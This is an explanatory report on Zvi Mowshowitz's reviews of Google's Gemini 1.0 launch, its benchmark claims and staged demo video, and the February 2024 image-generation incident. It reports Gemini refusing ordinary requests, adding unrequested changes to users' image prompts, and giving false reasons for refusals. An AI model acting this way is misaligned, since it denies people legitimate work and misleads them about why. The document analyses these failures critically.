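# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's Gemini 1.0 launch and the Gemini image-generation incident

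## What did Google release between December 2023 and February 2024, and who was judging it?

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023 as its answer to GPT-4, the strongest model from its rival OpenAI. The first generation, Gemini 1.0, came in three sizes: Ultra (the largest), Pro, and Nano (small enough to run on a phone). Over the next eleven weeks, Google put Pro and then Ultra into its chatbot, renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini, and added an image generator. Users then found that the generator was producing historically false pictures of people, and on 22 February 2024 Google turned off its ability to generate images of people.

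Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reviewed these releases as they came out. He uses chatbots heavily for everyday questions. He also worries about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and he read Gemini partly as evidence of how carefully a leading AI company works.

### Google's position before the launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google responded with Bard, which lagged behind. "Bard still sucks," Mowshowitz (2023) wrote in *AI #27*, the 31 August 2023 issue of his weekly newsletter, but he expected that to change soon. Google was reportedly going to deploy Gemini in December. Bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the odds of a release before the end of the year at 82 percent, with similar odds that Gemini would be better than GPT-4 on release.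 Mowshowitz expected both. He responded "that's it?" to reports that Gemini would have five times GPT-4's training computation by the end of 2023 and twenty times a year later.

The forecast was half right. Google released Gemini in December, but only the smaller models, and Mowshowitz ranked Pro "clearly behind GPT-4". Casey Newton, who interviewed two Google executives for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, considered Pro comparable to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, and expected Ultra to be the real competitor to GPT-4. Ultra reached the public two months later. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had used it for over a month before launch, began his review, One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced*, with "And then there were two." He thought no other model had come close to GPT-4 before then.

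Even before Gemini, Mowshowitz had been sending his son to Bard rather than ChatGPT for homework help. His December review, *Gemini 1.0* (2023), criticised the company instead. He wrote that Google had plenty of talent and resources, and that its central problem was "not wokeness" but the internal processes that slow or derail its products. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* recounts that eleven weeks later the conservative New York Post put Gemini's pictures on its cover. Critics' favourite word for the pictures was "woke".

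By then Mowshowitz thought that Google, after moving slowly, had started to rush. He explained why to the host Nathan Labenz in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*. The version he tested had bugs that Google would have caught with more time. For example, it gave him three different travel times between Berkeley and San Francisco's airport within one conversation. Google had also announced the next generation, Gemini 1.5, about a week after it began charging for Ultra, a schedule he thought no company would plan. He compared this with his own time at a game company, where management had ordered a launch on a Friday over the team's protests. He was inferring the rush from outside Google, though the release dates are public.

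### Models, chatbots and image models

Much of the argument over Gemini depends on which part of the system did what, and Google's habit of giving several parts the same name makes that harder to tell.

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. The two versions of Nano have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. A chatbot is the product built around the model, including the app or web page, the record of the conversation, the links to services such as maps and search, and any filters the company adds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* distinguishes the two in the February launch, with Ultra 1.0 as the language model and Gemini Advanced as the chatbot that subscribers get for $19.99 a month.

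A developer shapes the model's behaviour in stages. It first trains the model on an enormous body of material. The result, a base model, can continue a text but has no settled habit of answering questions or of declining them. The developer then fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. One kind of fine-tuning uses human feedback. People look at pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

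1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores. The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Google was still applying it to Ultra when Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, announced the family. (Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.)

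In *AI #50* (2024), Mowshowitz reported that the researcher David Rozado had given political questionnaires to base models and publicly released chatbots. The chatbots came out left-libertarian, while the base models came out in the centre. Mowshowitz concluded that the lean comes from the answers raters prefer. The test is rough, because a model's answers can shift with the wording of the questions, but the comparison does suggest that the lean enters during fine-tuning.

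A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary language, that the developer places before every conversation and that the user does not normally see. It does not change the model's weights, so a developer can edit it in minutes, whereas fine-tuning takes a new round of training.

Pichai and Hassabis presented Gemini as "natively multimodal", meaning that Google trained it from the start on text, images, audio and video together instead of joining separate models afterwards. Mowshowitz noted in December that Google boasted of Gemini's ability to mix text and images in its output but showed almost no evidence of it. The February 2024 image tool combined separate models. Gemini passed requests to Imagen 2, an image model, and Google had fine-tuned a version of it for this purpose, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Context Is Everything*. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over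 cautious' middle manager* compares the chatbot to a manager who takes a request, adds an interpretation and passes it down the line. In this step, called prompt rewriting, the chatbot sends the image model its own version of the request, which may contain words the user never typed.

A fault in a picture could therefore come from the image model's training, its fine-tuning, the chatbot's instructions or the rewriting. A refusal, where the chatbot declines to do what the user asked, could come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or a filter, and in either case the user sees only the result.

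### The releases and the posts in order

- 6 December 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0. From that day Bard ran on a fine-tuned version of Pro, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and Nano ran on the Pixel 8 Pro phone. Google held Ultra back for safety checks, including attacks by outside testers.
- 7 December 2023. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 1.0* appeared on LessWrong. He counted the delay of Ultra as Google's biggest safety precaution, although Google had not labelled it one: Pro, too weak to be dangerous, would serve as "a gigantic beta test".
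- About 1 February 2024. Google added image generation to Bard. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, put the launch three weeks before 23 February.
- 8 February 2024. In Google's *Bard becomes Gemini* the company renamed the chatbot and opened Gemini Advanced to subscribers. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) linked to Mollick's review the same day. Mowshowitz, who had also had early access, gave his first impressions in *AI #50*, likewise on the day of launch, and made Gemini Advanced his default for most questions. His remark there on the new image tool concerned copyright: a request for a video-game plumber produced Mario.
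- 15 February 2024. Mowshowitz published *The Third Gemini* (2024), a collection of other people's verdicts on Gemini Advanced. Within half an hour, as he noted in *The One and a Half Gemini* (2024), Google announced Gemini 1.5. Its Pro version could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, about 700,000 words, and Google rated its quality as comparable to Ultra's for less computation.
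- 20 February 2024. On the Tuesday evening, complaints about Gemini's pictures of people began to spread on social media. *The One and a Half Gemini*, which came out that week, put the matter off to a later post.
- 22 February 2024. Google paused the generation of pictures of people on the Thursday morning. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported the pause at midday and named Elon Musk among the critics. Mowshowitz published *The Gemini Incident* the same day. Its first title was *Gemini Has a Problem*.
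- 23 February 2024. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's own account of the failure.
- 27 February 2024. Mowshowitz followed with *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), mostly about the chatbot's written answers. He retried several of the notorious requests that Tuesday and recorded which ones still failed.
- 29 February 2024. *AI #53* (2024), the regular weekly instalment, dealt with the fallout and with a memo that Pichai had sent to Google's staff.

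### How Mowshowitz reviews a model

*Don't Worry About the Vase* appears on Substack and WordPress, and Mowshowitz cross-posts it to LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of AI. He told Labenz that a weekly instalment averages 10,000 to 12,000 words, including quotations. The recurring headings reflect his interests. *AI #27* opens with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" (mundane utility is his term for an AI system's everyday usefulness) and includes "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" much further down.

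Mowshowitz was not very worried about the safety measures for Gemini 1.0, since the model had no frightening new abilities. He paid more attention to how honestly DeepMind reported its results, which he treated as "an important sign for their commitment to safety". On this view, a company that makes its test scores look better than they are needs watching when a model really is dangerous.

Mowshowitz's posts consist largely of quotations from users, engineers and critics, each followed by his verdict in a sentence or two. In *Gemini 1.0* he quoted Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the software company Replit, who thought that Google's demonstration video showed a fundamental change in how people work with computers. Mowshowitz said he had found the video dull but was "probably selling it short somewhat". The AI critic Gary Marcus argued that Gemini was bad news for OpenAI's investors because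 it matched GPT-4, and also a sign that the whole technology might be levelling off because it did no better. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus was having it both ways. He went through Pichai's memo in the same manner, almost line by line. His much later review of a successor model, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, still sets out the advice of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and grades it.

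Mowshowitz tests models by asking them what he would have asked that day anyway, and he avoids trick questions. He told Labenz that finding out where a model is stupid or how to make it do harm is other people's job. With Gemini Advanced, his testing included working through a technical paper he had never got round to, asking a question every paragraph or two. This method shows whether a chatbot is useful to someone like him better than it shows how the chatbot handles other work. In *AI #50* he calls Gemini Advanced excellent for code, but he also mentions that he has not been asking GPT-4 for code, so that praise deserves less weight than his praise for its explanations.

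He also corrects himself in public. In a note now at the top of *Gemini 1.0*, he admits that he "did not fully appreciate how fake" the demonstration video was, and further down he says plainly that Google faked it. He was more trusting in the first version, but he overwrote that verdict, and its clearest remaining trace is a reader's comment asking what he meant by saying that the video was not faked. He has also revised his standards. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a later review, he said he had begun to give much more weight to how fast a model responds.

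Mowshowitz's quotations are not a random sample, because most come from Twitter users he follows or whose posts reach him, and people with strong reactions post more. He knows this, and when he quoted an enthusiastic tester in *The One and a Half Gemini*, he added that he had seen the comment only because Hassabis had reposted it. *The Third Gemini* is a better check on his judgement, because there he searched for reviews, found fewer than he expected, and reported that the reviewers liked Gemini Advanced less than he did. Most placed it slightly to modestly behind ChatGPT.

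Mowshowitz also had ties to Google. Someone working on the product had offered him early access and wanted his comments before launch, but he told Labenz that nobody tried to influence what he wrote. Mollick, who also had early access, told his readers that he takes no money from AI laboratories and does not show them his reviews in advance. Mowshowitz owned Google stock too, and wrote in *AI #27* that he had long been "overweight" in it, meaning that he held more than its share of the market would suggest. Both ties would tend to make a reviewer kinder, which is some reason to discount his enthusiasm for Gemini Advanced, but they do not explain his harsh words about the video and the pictures.

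## Did Gemini 1.0 live up to Google's claims?

Google's Gemini Team claimed in its launch technical report, *Gemini* (2023), that Ultra had set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The most prominent record was a score of 90.04 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. The previous record was 86.4 percent, and the exam's creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8 percent. The public could not try Ultra for another two months, so the first arguments were about how Google had calculated its results.

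### How Ultra scored 90 percent

The usual way to give a model this exam is "5-shot" prompting. The model sees five sample questions with their answers, then the real question, and picks an option. Google's headline score came from a longer procedure, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. (A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.) For each question:

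1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, which differ because each contains some randomness, and each ends in an answer.
2. If the most popular answer's share of the 32 passes a set threshold, that answer counts.
3. If it falls short, Google discards all 32 and takes the single answer that the model rates most likely, with no written reasoning.

If the threshold is 60 percent and the votes on a question are 24 for B, 5 for C, 2 for A and 1 for D, the model answers B, which has 75 percent. If the votes are 13 for A, 11 for C, 6 for B and 2 for D, A leads with only 41 percent. The model then ignores the votes and gives the answer it finds most likely without reasoning, which could be C. Google set each model's real threshold using a separate batch of practice questions.

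| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, majority vote only | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers with the threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points under the usual method and led by about the same margin under Google's. Voting alone raised Ultra's score by one point, and the fallback in step 3 raised it by another five, while GPT-4 gained nothing from the fallback. For Ultra, the two ways of answering must therefore have failed on different questions, and the size of the majority must have been a good guide to which one to trust.

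Google did apply the procedure to both models, and it printed the unfavourable 5-shot scores in the same table. But people using a chatbot do not get 32 attempts and a vote, and Mowshowitz wished for a setting that would do this for him. He also noted that GPT-4 could reach 89 percent with creative prompting, and he joked about how narrowly Ultra had cleared 90. On an exam of about 14,000 questions, Ultra scored roughly six questions above 90 percent and about 34 above the human estimate. On 12 December, Microsoft researchers reported 90.10 percent for GPT-4 using their own elaborate prompting method.

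The exam also has too many errors for Ultra's quarter-point lead over human experts to be meaningful. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49 percent of the exam's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key.

### The other records

Mowshowitz passed on investor Joey Krug's complaint that Google had fudged its comparisons across the board. Google's own tables support part of the complaint. Google claimed that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, by more than five points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. But Ultra's 62.4 percent came from a majority vote over 32 answers to each question, while GPT-4V's 56.8 percent came from a single answer. When both models give one answer, Ultra's lead shrinks to 2.6 points.

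The count of 30 records also includes five speech tests that Google ran on Pro and the smaller Nano but not on Ultra. Google wrote in *Gemini* that it had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio. On two of the image tests, older models that Google had fine-tuned for the task scored higher than Ultra, though Google considered the comparison unfair to a general model.

One of the two misses was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. Ultra scored 87.8 percent, against GPT-4's 95.3. Google raised the possibility of contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its score. It gave Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training questions, and the score rose to 96.0 percent. (Google prompted the model with one example here and with ten for the 87.8, so the two figures are not strictly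 comparable.) The experiment shows how easily exposure can raise a HellaSwag score, but Google could not test whether GPT-4 had that exposure. Mowshowitz took Google's discussion as a strong hint that it had, but still found Ultra's result disappointing.

Similar exposure improved Pro's score on FLEURS, a speech test in 62 languages. Pro got 7.6 percent of words wrong after training on the test's own training set. Without that training, it got 15.8 percent wrong, worse than the 11.8 percent for Google's older speech model. Google disclosed this but still counted the result as a record.

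The best evidence comes from questions too new or too private to have leaked into the models' training data. On Natural2Code, a set of programming tasks written by Google, Ultra scored 74.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 73.9. On 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions, Ultra solved 32 percent and GPT-4 solved 30 percent, a difference of three questions. These results suggest the two models were about equally strong, with Ultra perhaps slightly ahead. The Batch's *Google’s Answer to GPT-4, Europe's Restrictions on AI, Open Source’s New Champion* called the metrics misleading, partly because OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo had already surpassed the model Google chose for comparison.

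### "4.03 GPTs"

Mowshowitz tried to put all this into one number. He took the eight text benchmarks on which Google listed a score for GPT-3.5 and averaged them for each model. GPT-3.5 came to 61, GPT-4 to 79.05 and Ultra to 80.1. He then placed Ultra on a scale made from OpenAI's version numbers, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are half a unit apart:

4 + 0.5 × (80.1 − 79.05) / (79.05 − 61) = 4 + 0.5 × 1.05 / 18.05 ≈ 4.03

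He raised this to 4.1, partly because improvements matter more as scores approach the maximum. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves a model's errors, while going from 50 to 55 removes a tenth of them. The adjustment is large, since a plain average would give 4.1 only with a lead of 3.6 points. He also assumed for this purpose that Google had not picked the benchmarks for their results, which was generous given that he had just accused it of gaming one of them.

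The average shows that Ultra was much closer to GPT-4 than GPT-4 was to GPT-3.5, even when the inputs change. With the 5-shot MMLU scores the result is 4.01, and without HellaSwag it is 4.06. But the second decimal place depends on choices like these, and the scale can't be extended to a "GPT-5", which would have to average 115 percent because a full unit is worth 36 points. The calculation also covers only text questions with answers that a computer can mark.

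### The demonstration video

Google's video "Hands-on with Gemini" reached a million views in about a day, according to TechCrunch. In it, a person draws, gestures and shuffles cups while chatting with Gemini, which seems to watch through a camera and immediately answers aloud. Google disclosed in a note under the YouTube video that it had cut delays and shortened the answers. But it had changed much more, as Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023) recounts. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the team had given Gemini still frames and typed prompts, and Google had dubbed in the spoken conversation afterwards.

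Google had published much of this itself on the day of the launch. Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, a post for developers, set out many of the prompts, and they differ from the scenes in the video:

- In the video, Gemini sees a hand making silent gestures and announces that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. Chen showed it all three hand positions together and added the hint that it was a game. When he showed it the fist alone and asked for a description, Gemini described a person knocking on a door.
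- The speaker in the video asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order. The typed prompt also told Gemini to consider the distance from the sun. Without that hint the puzzle has no single answer, as one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out, because the three are already in order of mass.
- Gemini appears to follow a ball under moving cups just by watching. Chen numbered the positions and worked through two swaps, writing down where the ball was after each, before asking about a third. He admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model.

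Google defended the video. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president who ran Bard, told a conference that it was "completely real", including the prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at Google DeepMind, posted that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also published a version of the planets prompt without the hint about the sun, although TechCrunch noted that this version told Gemini it was an expert on planets.

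The video showed real answers from Gemini in a conversation that did not take place. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article defended it better than Hsiao did, arguing that turning speech into text and picking frames from a video are ordinary engineering, so leaving them out made the demonstration more reliable without changing the reasoning on show. This is a fair defence of the dubbed voice and the still frames, but not of the hints and worked examples, which did some of the reasoning that viewers would credit to Gemini.

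Mowshowitz was wrong about the video at first. His post quoted one person who recommended comparing it with the actual prompts and another who thought it might be cherry-picked but was not faked, and he agreed with the second. A reader asked what he meant and explained that the team had fed in photos and text and assembled the video afterwards. Mowshowitz replied that this was "more fake than I realized". The reader then linked to Chen's post, and Mowshowitz corrected his review.

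Chen also previewed Gemini producing its own pictures, which he contrasted with passing an instruction to a separate image model. But the February tool did pass instructions to a separate model.

### Honesty and the staged release

Mowshowitz, who read honest reporting as evidence of commitment to safety, saw worrying signs at this launch that DeepMind was willing to "twist quite a ways". He did not explain the link between honesty and safety, but it is easy to infer, because outsiders learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon mainly from the developer's own tests. *Gemini* described such tests, which a group outside the model's development team ran, and promised more details in a later report, so until then readers had to rely on Google's account.

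Ultra scored 83.7 or 90.0 percent on MMLU depending on the testing method, so a developer can influence its model's score by choosing the method. A company that wanted its model to look less dangerous could just as easily choose the method that produces the lower score.

Google's marketing is still weak evidence about its safety testing. Different people usually do the two jobs, and marketers are tempted to exaggerate a model's abilities, while safety testers are tempted to play them down. Google also published most of the figures and prompts that its critics used against it. The video supports Mowshowitz's worry more strongly, because someone who watched it without opening the developer post would have been misled.

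Mowshowitz did approve of Google releasing Pro to the public while holding Ultra back, and called this the biggest safety precaution of the launch. Google said it was using the delay for safety checks on Ultra. It did not present the public use of Pro as a precaution, though millions of people would find Pro's faults first and so help Google adjust the stronger model. This approach works only for faults that the two models share, and it could not reveal much about products Google had not yet built, such as the image generator. Holding Ultra back also meant that for two months nobody outside Google could check the scores it was advertising.

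### Gemini Advanced in use

Mowshowitz made Gemini Advanced his default in February 2024 because he found it very good at explaining things and answering factual questions. He planned to pay for both Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT, and did not know which he would keep if he had to choose.

His biggest complaint was that it refused too much. It often told him how to do a task when he wanted it done, and he found it extremely hard to get an estimate or a probability out of it. He compared it to a doctor who tells a patient that it could be cancer but will not say whether the chance is 1 percent or 90. (He wrote about politically lopsided refusals only later, after the trouble over the pictures.)

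Google had trained Gemini Pro to be cautious in a related way, by admitting when a question had no answer, for example because it rested on a false premise. Pro did so on 69 percent of such questions in Google's test, up from none before the training. Mowshowitz wrote in December that this sounded as if "the fun police are out in force". The training may also have made Pro more reluctant to answer questions that have an uncertain answer, but that is a guess.

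Mowshowitz also ran two polls of his readers, one on general use and one on code. In both, many more people preferred GPT-4 than Gemini, although a majority considered Gemini at least roughly equal.

Individual testers disagreed widely. One programmer gave Gemini Advanced a week's worth of his GPT-4 requests and preferred its answer on 22 of 26. If the models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to Gemini would occur about once in 3,700 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. He had also developed his habits on GPT-4, which should have favoured it. But he was only one person, he knew which model had written each answer, and his requests were for Python and JavaScript code. Another user reported that Gemini refused complicated coding questions that GPT-4 solved.

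A tester on Reddit spent several days comparing the models and gave GPT-4 Turbo five categories to Gemini's four. GPT-4 Turbo won on reasoning, coding, accuracy, willingness to do tasks, and extra features such as image recognition. Gemini won on creative writing, conversation, speed and having no cap on messages, though the last two have more to do with the service than with the model's intelligence. The same tester thought the older Pro beat Gemini Advanced at several things, including reasoning. In the revised version of *Gemini*, however, Google reported that Gemini Advanced was better at following instructions. It obeyed every instruction in 54 percent of a set of complicated prompts, compared with 38.5 percent for the chatbot running on Pro.

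Some of the disagreement came from how people tested Gemini. The YouTube channel AI Explained told Gemini that someone owns three cars today and sold two last year, and Gemini answered that the person owns one. When the channel gave step-by-step instructions instead, Gemini was reliably right and ChatGPT was right about half the time. Mowshowitz thought Gemini had learned to assume people mention facts because they matter, an assumption that works well on ordinary questions but badly on trick ones.

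Ethan Mollick's verdict in One Useful Thing was close to the average of these. He called Gemini Advanced "clearly a GPT-4 class model", better than GPT-4 at explanations and at working with images and search, but worse at using code and at some hard writing tasks. He also asked why Google had only matched GPT-4. He suggested that the technology might have reached its limit, that OpenAI might have a secret nobody could copy, or that the match might be a coincidence. He thought it most likely that Google had trained Gemini to GPT-4's level and stopped there, with better models on the way.

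Mowshowitz predicted in December that GPT-4 Turbo would still top the leaderboards for practical work with text. He was right, though he himself preferred Gemini. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers, GPT-4 Turbo stayed first until late March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it.

### The models that followed

Mollick's guess that better models were coming proved correct within a week. In Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new mid-sized model beat Ultra on 17 of 31 benchmarks, including 10 of the 13 text benchmarks, although Ultra still did better on most of the image and audio tests.

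Mowshowitz has continued to examine how candid Google is about its releases. When he reviewed the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, he did not think the model posed a catastrophic danger, but he complained that Google had withheld important information or made it hard to find.

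## What went wrong with Gemini's images and answers, and why?

In February 2024, Gemini drew people of colour when users asked for America's founding fathers, popes, Vikings or German soldiers of the 1930s. It also refused many requests for images of white people. Mowshowitz noted that users got these results without tricks or repeated attempts. He added that requests for "a happy man" or for the founders of Google went wrong too.

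### Variety, refusals and false reasons

The misplaced diversity in Gemini's images got the most attention, but its refusals were a separate fault. Ross Douthat's New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) reports that Gemini refused requests for groups specified as white but accepted the same requests for other races. Gemini also lectured users about "harmful stereotypes" when they asked for a picture in the style of Norman Rockwell, the painter of small-town America.

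Gemini also sometimes gave false reasons for refusing. It said it wouldn't draw a white drill rapper because drill, a style of rap, has its roots in particular communities, but it drew a female drill rapper with a gun. Mowshowitz called this lying to the user, since Gemini would have refused the white rapper whatever the music's origins. But a chatbot generates its explanations the same way as its other answers, so a false explanation doesn't show that anyone at Google wrote it.

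### How a request became a picture

Google was trying to solve a real problem with image models, which draw the most common version of a thing too often. If 70 percent of the doctors in the training pictures are men, a model that always draws the most likely doctor will draw only men. Platformer quotes the journalist John Herrman as saying that an early version of the image generator Midjourney tended to respond to the prompt "woman" with a pouting, slightly sexualised white woman. The problem also affects objects. Gary Marcus found that Imagen 4, a later Google model, still had trouble drawing a watch showing any time but 10:10, the usual time in advertisements (he gives examples in *Image generation*). Google had also seen the problem in its own work. *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Android Authority's summary of a WIRED investigation,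 reports that early prototypes of Gemini's image generator produced racial stereotypes.

Google's remedy was to rewrite the user's request. Mike Solana described the steps from interviews with unnamed employees (Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*):

1. A user asks for an auto mechanic, and Gemini recognises that this is a request for a picture.
2. Gemini passes it to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests. Google had fine-tuned this model on examples from a third language model, which worked from pages of instructions about diversity.
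3. The smaller model writes several new requests, such as an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench.
4. The image model, Imagen 2, checks these requests against Google's safety rules, draws the pictures, and checks them again before the user sees them.

Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies and his sources are anonymous, so the details are uncertain. But one of Mowshowitz's readers described a way to expose the rewriting: if a request ended "with a sign that says", the words Gemini added would appear on the sign. In the reader's example, a request for a historically accurate medieval English king produced an image with "black african" on the sign. Those words were added even though the request said "historically accurate", and none of the steps above checks whether variety makes sense in the scene.

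Rewriting explains the variety but not the refusals, because adding words to a request sent to the image model doesn't make the chatbot decline it. Raghavan said the refusals happened because the model had become "way more cautious" than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

Mowshowitz agreed with the aim of showing varied people, so that someone who asks for a person walking a dog gets the range of people who walk dogs. He had seen DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, produce too little variety. He had asked it for executives around a table, each with a finger on their nose, and specified that half should be women, but DALL-E 3 ignored that and he gave up. Leaving an image model alone can therefore cause problems too. He objected that Gemini added far too much variety, in places where it made no sense, and overrode what users had asked for.

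### Google's explanations

Google first responded on 21 February, when Jack Krawczyk, who led product work on Gemini, defended varied pictures for open-ended requests and said Google would fix the historical images. Mowshowitz thought this response was perhaps as good as anyone could have expected, but "not remotely good enough", because Gemini was also changing requests that were not open-ended.

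The next day, Mowshowitz praised Google's pause. He wrote that a company should quickly shut down a system that is "acting crazy" and leave it off until confident that it is fixed, even if that makes the company look stupid. But he worried that Google was afraid of mistakes in only one direction and would make its products less useful to avoid them.

In his explanation on 23 February, Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. Mowshowitz liked the principle and wanted Google to apply it to written answers, but he called the explanation "highly disingenuous" because it did not say how Google could have missed faults this large. He also rejected the excuse that Gemini serves people all over the world, since Gemini had his location and could have used it. "Disingenuous" is a little harsh, since Raghavan admitted both the false pictures and the refusals,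 but he did not say what testing Google had done before the launch.

In his memo to staff the following week, Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. Mowshowitz was glad the memo covered text as well as images. He thought its talk of offended users missed the point, and that it would be hard to hold Google to the promises. He preferred Demis Hassabis's statement on the podcast *Hard Fork* that users should get what they request.

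In a video from early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly by not testing thoroughly, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. Brin did not know why the model leaned left in many cases, and said that Google had not intended it. He added that any text model would say strange things under close testing. Mowshowitz had some sympathy for that point, but he rejected Brin's description of the failures as "corner cases" and thought Gemini was much worse than usual. Brin also said that Gemini should already be at least 80 percent better on the test cases Google had covered, though that is weak evidence of improvement on requests nobody had yet complained about.

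### One-sided and evasive answers

After Google switched off pictures of people, users turned to Gemini's written answers. The journalist Tim Carney found that it would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. According to Ben Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery, it would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish. In other examples Mowshowitz collected, Gemini would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God, and it would give advice on earning cryptocurrency by staking Ethereum but not by mining Bitcoin.

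Mowshowitz's test was to reverse the request. In his view, a chatbot that won't argue either side of whether to have children is annoying and less useful, but one that argues only one side is steering its users. If Carney's example was not a fluke, he considered it much worse than historically inaccurate pictures.

Gemini also avoided answering questions with obvious answers. When asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, it replied that it was hard to say. The statistician Nate Silver tried the question and got much the same answer. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reports that Gemini called a similar question about Barack Obama and Hitler inappropriate. Mowshowitz asked Gemini for examples of acts that are clearly right or wrong, then asked about its own examples. It came close to saying that it is right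 to help someone in need, but said that whether it is right to tell the truth is a complex question.

Mowshowitz understood why a company would want noncommittal answers, since critics can quote any definite one. But critics could also quote Gemini's refusal to choose between Musk's memes and Hitler. He suggested that Gemini could decline to make any value judgements, however silly the question, and offer only relevant considerations. Google instead changed the answer about Musk, and Gemini began calling the comparison deeply offensive. Mowshowitz thought this created a new problem, because once a chatbot condemns one comparison, its neutrality about the next starts to look like an opinion.

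Mowshowitz was cautious about trusting these examples. When he retried some on 27 February, Gemini wrote the toast to Jeff Bezos that it had refused to write for another user, but it still would not recommend eating more meat. Carney's request now produced a weak argument for having children that included a warning about the environment, though Google might have changed the answer after 2.6 million people had seen the original. Mowshowitz also defended Gemini's widely mocked answer about paedophilia, which he thought reasonably distinguished attraction from action.

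A single pair of screenshots is weak evidence of bias. If a chatbot refused half of all requests at random, a user who tried a request and its mirror image once each would get one answer and one refusal half the time. People then share the pairs that annoy them. Mowshowitz recommended repeating a request, rewording it and trying its mirror image. He thought people would have exposed most flukes among the examples with millions of views. He also cited an attempt to measure Gemini's politics that found it less extreme overall than the screenshots suggested, though he doubted such tests would catch everything.

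### Accident or intent

Google meant to add variety, as Raghavan said. The dispute was over whether anyone at Google also wanted the results, or knew about them and released the product anyway.

Casey Newton of Platformer thought the refusals were a bug, because Google had said that Gemini was "missing the mark". This is weak evidence, since a company would probably say that whether or not the refusals were a bug. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* likewise blames a brittle technical fix, not a conspiracy.

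Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before Google fired her, argued in TIME that developers should list a product's foreseeable uses, including misuses, and design for each. She said Gemini needed to tell whether a user wanted a historical scene or a diverse one, but Google had given it a "one size fits all" approach. She guessed that the people with the skill to foresee this had too little power. Mowshowitz found her proposed system reasonable and had some sympathy with her explanation. But he thought Google had also intentionally overridden what users wanted, which more skill would not have fixed.

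Silver argued that the results were too predictable to be an oversight, because requests for Vikings or hockey players are ordinary uses of an image generator. Thompson first attributed the pictures to fear of criticism. After seeing Gemini's written answers, he blamed Google's culture, arguing that years of dominance in search had let some employees believe they should tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove those employees and the managers who had indulged them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

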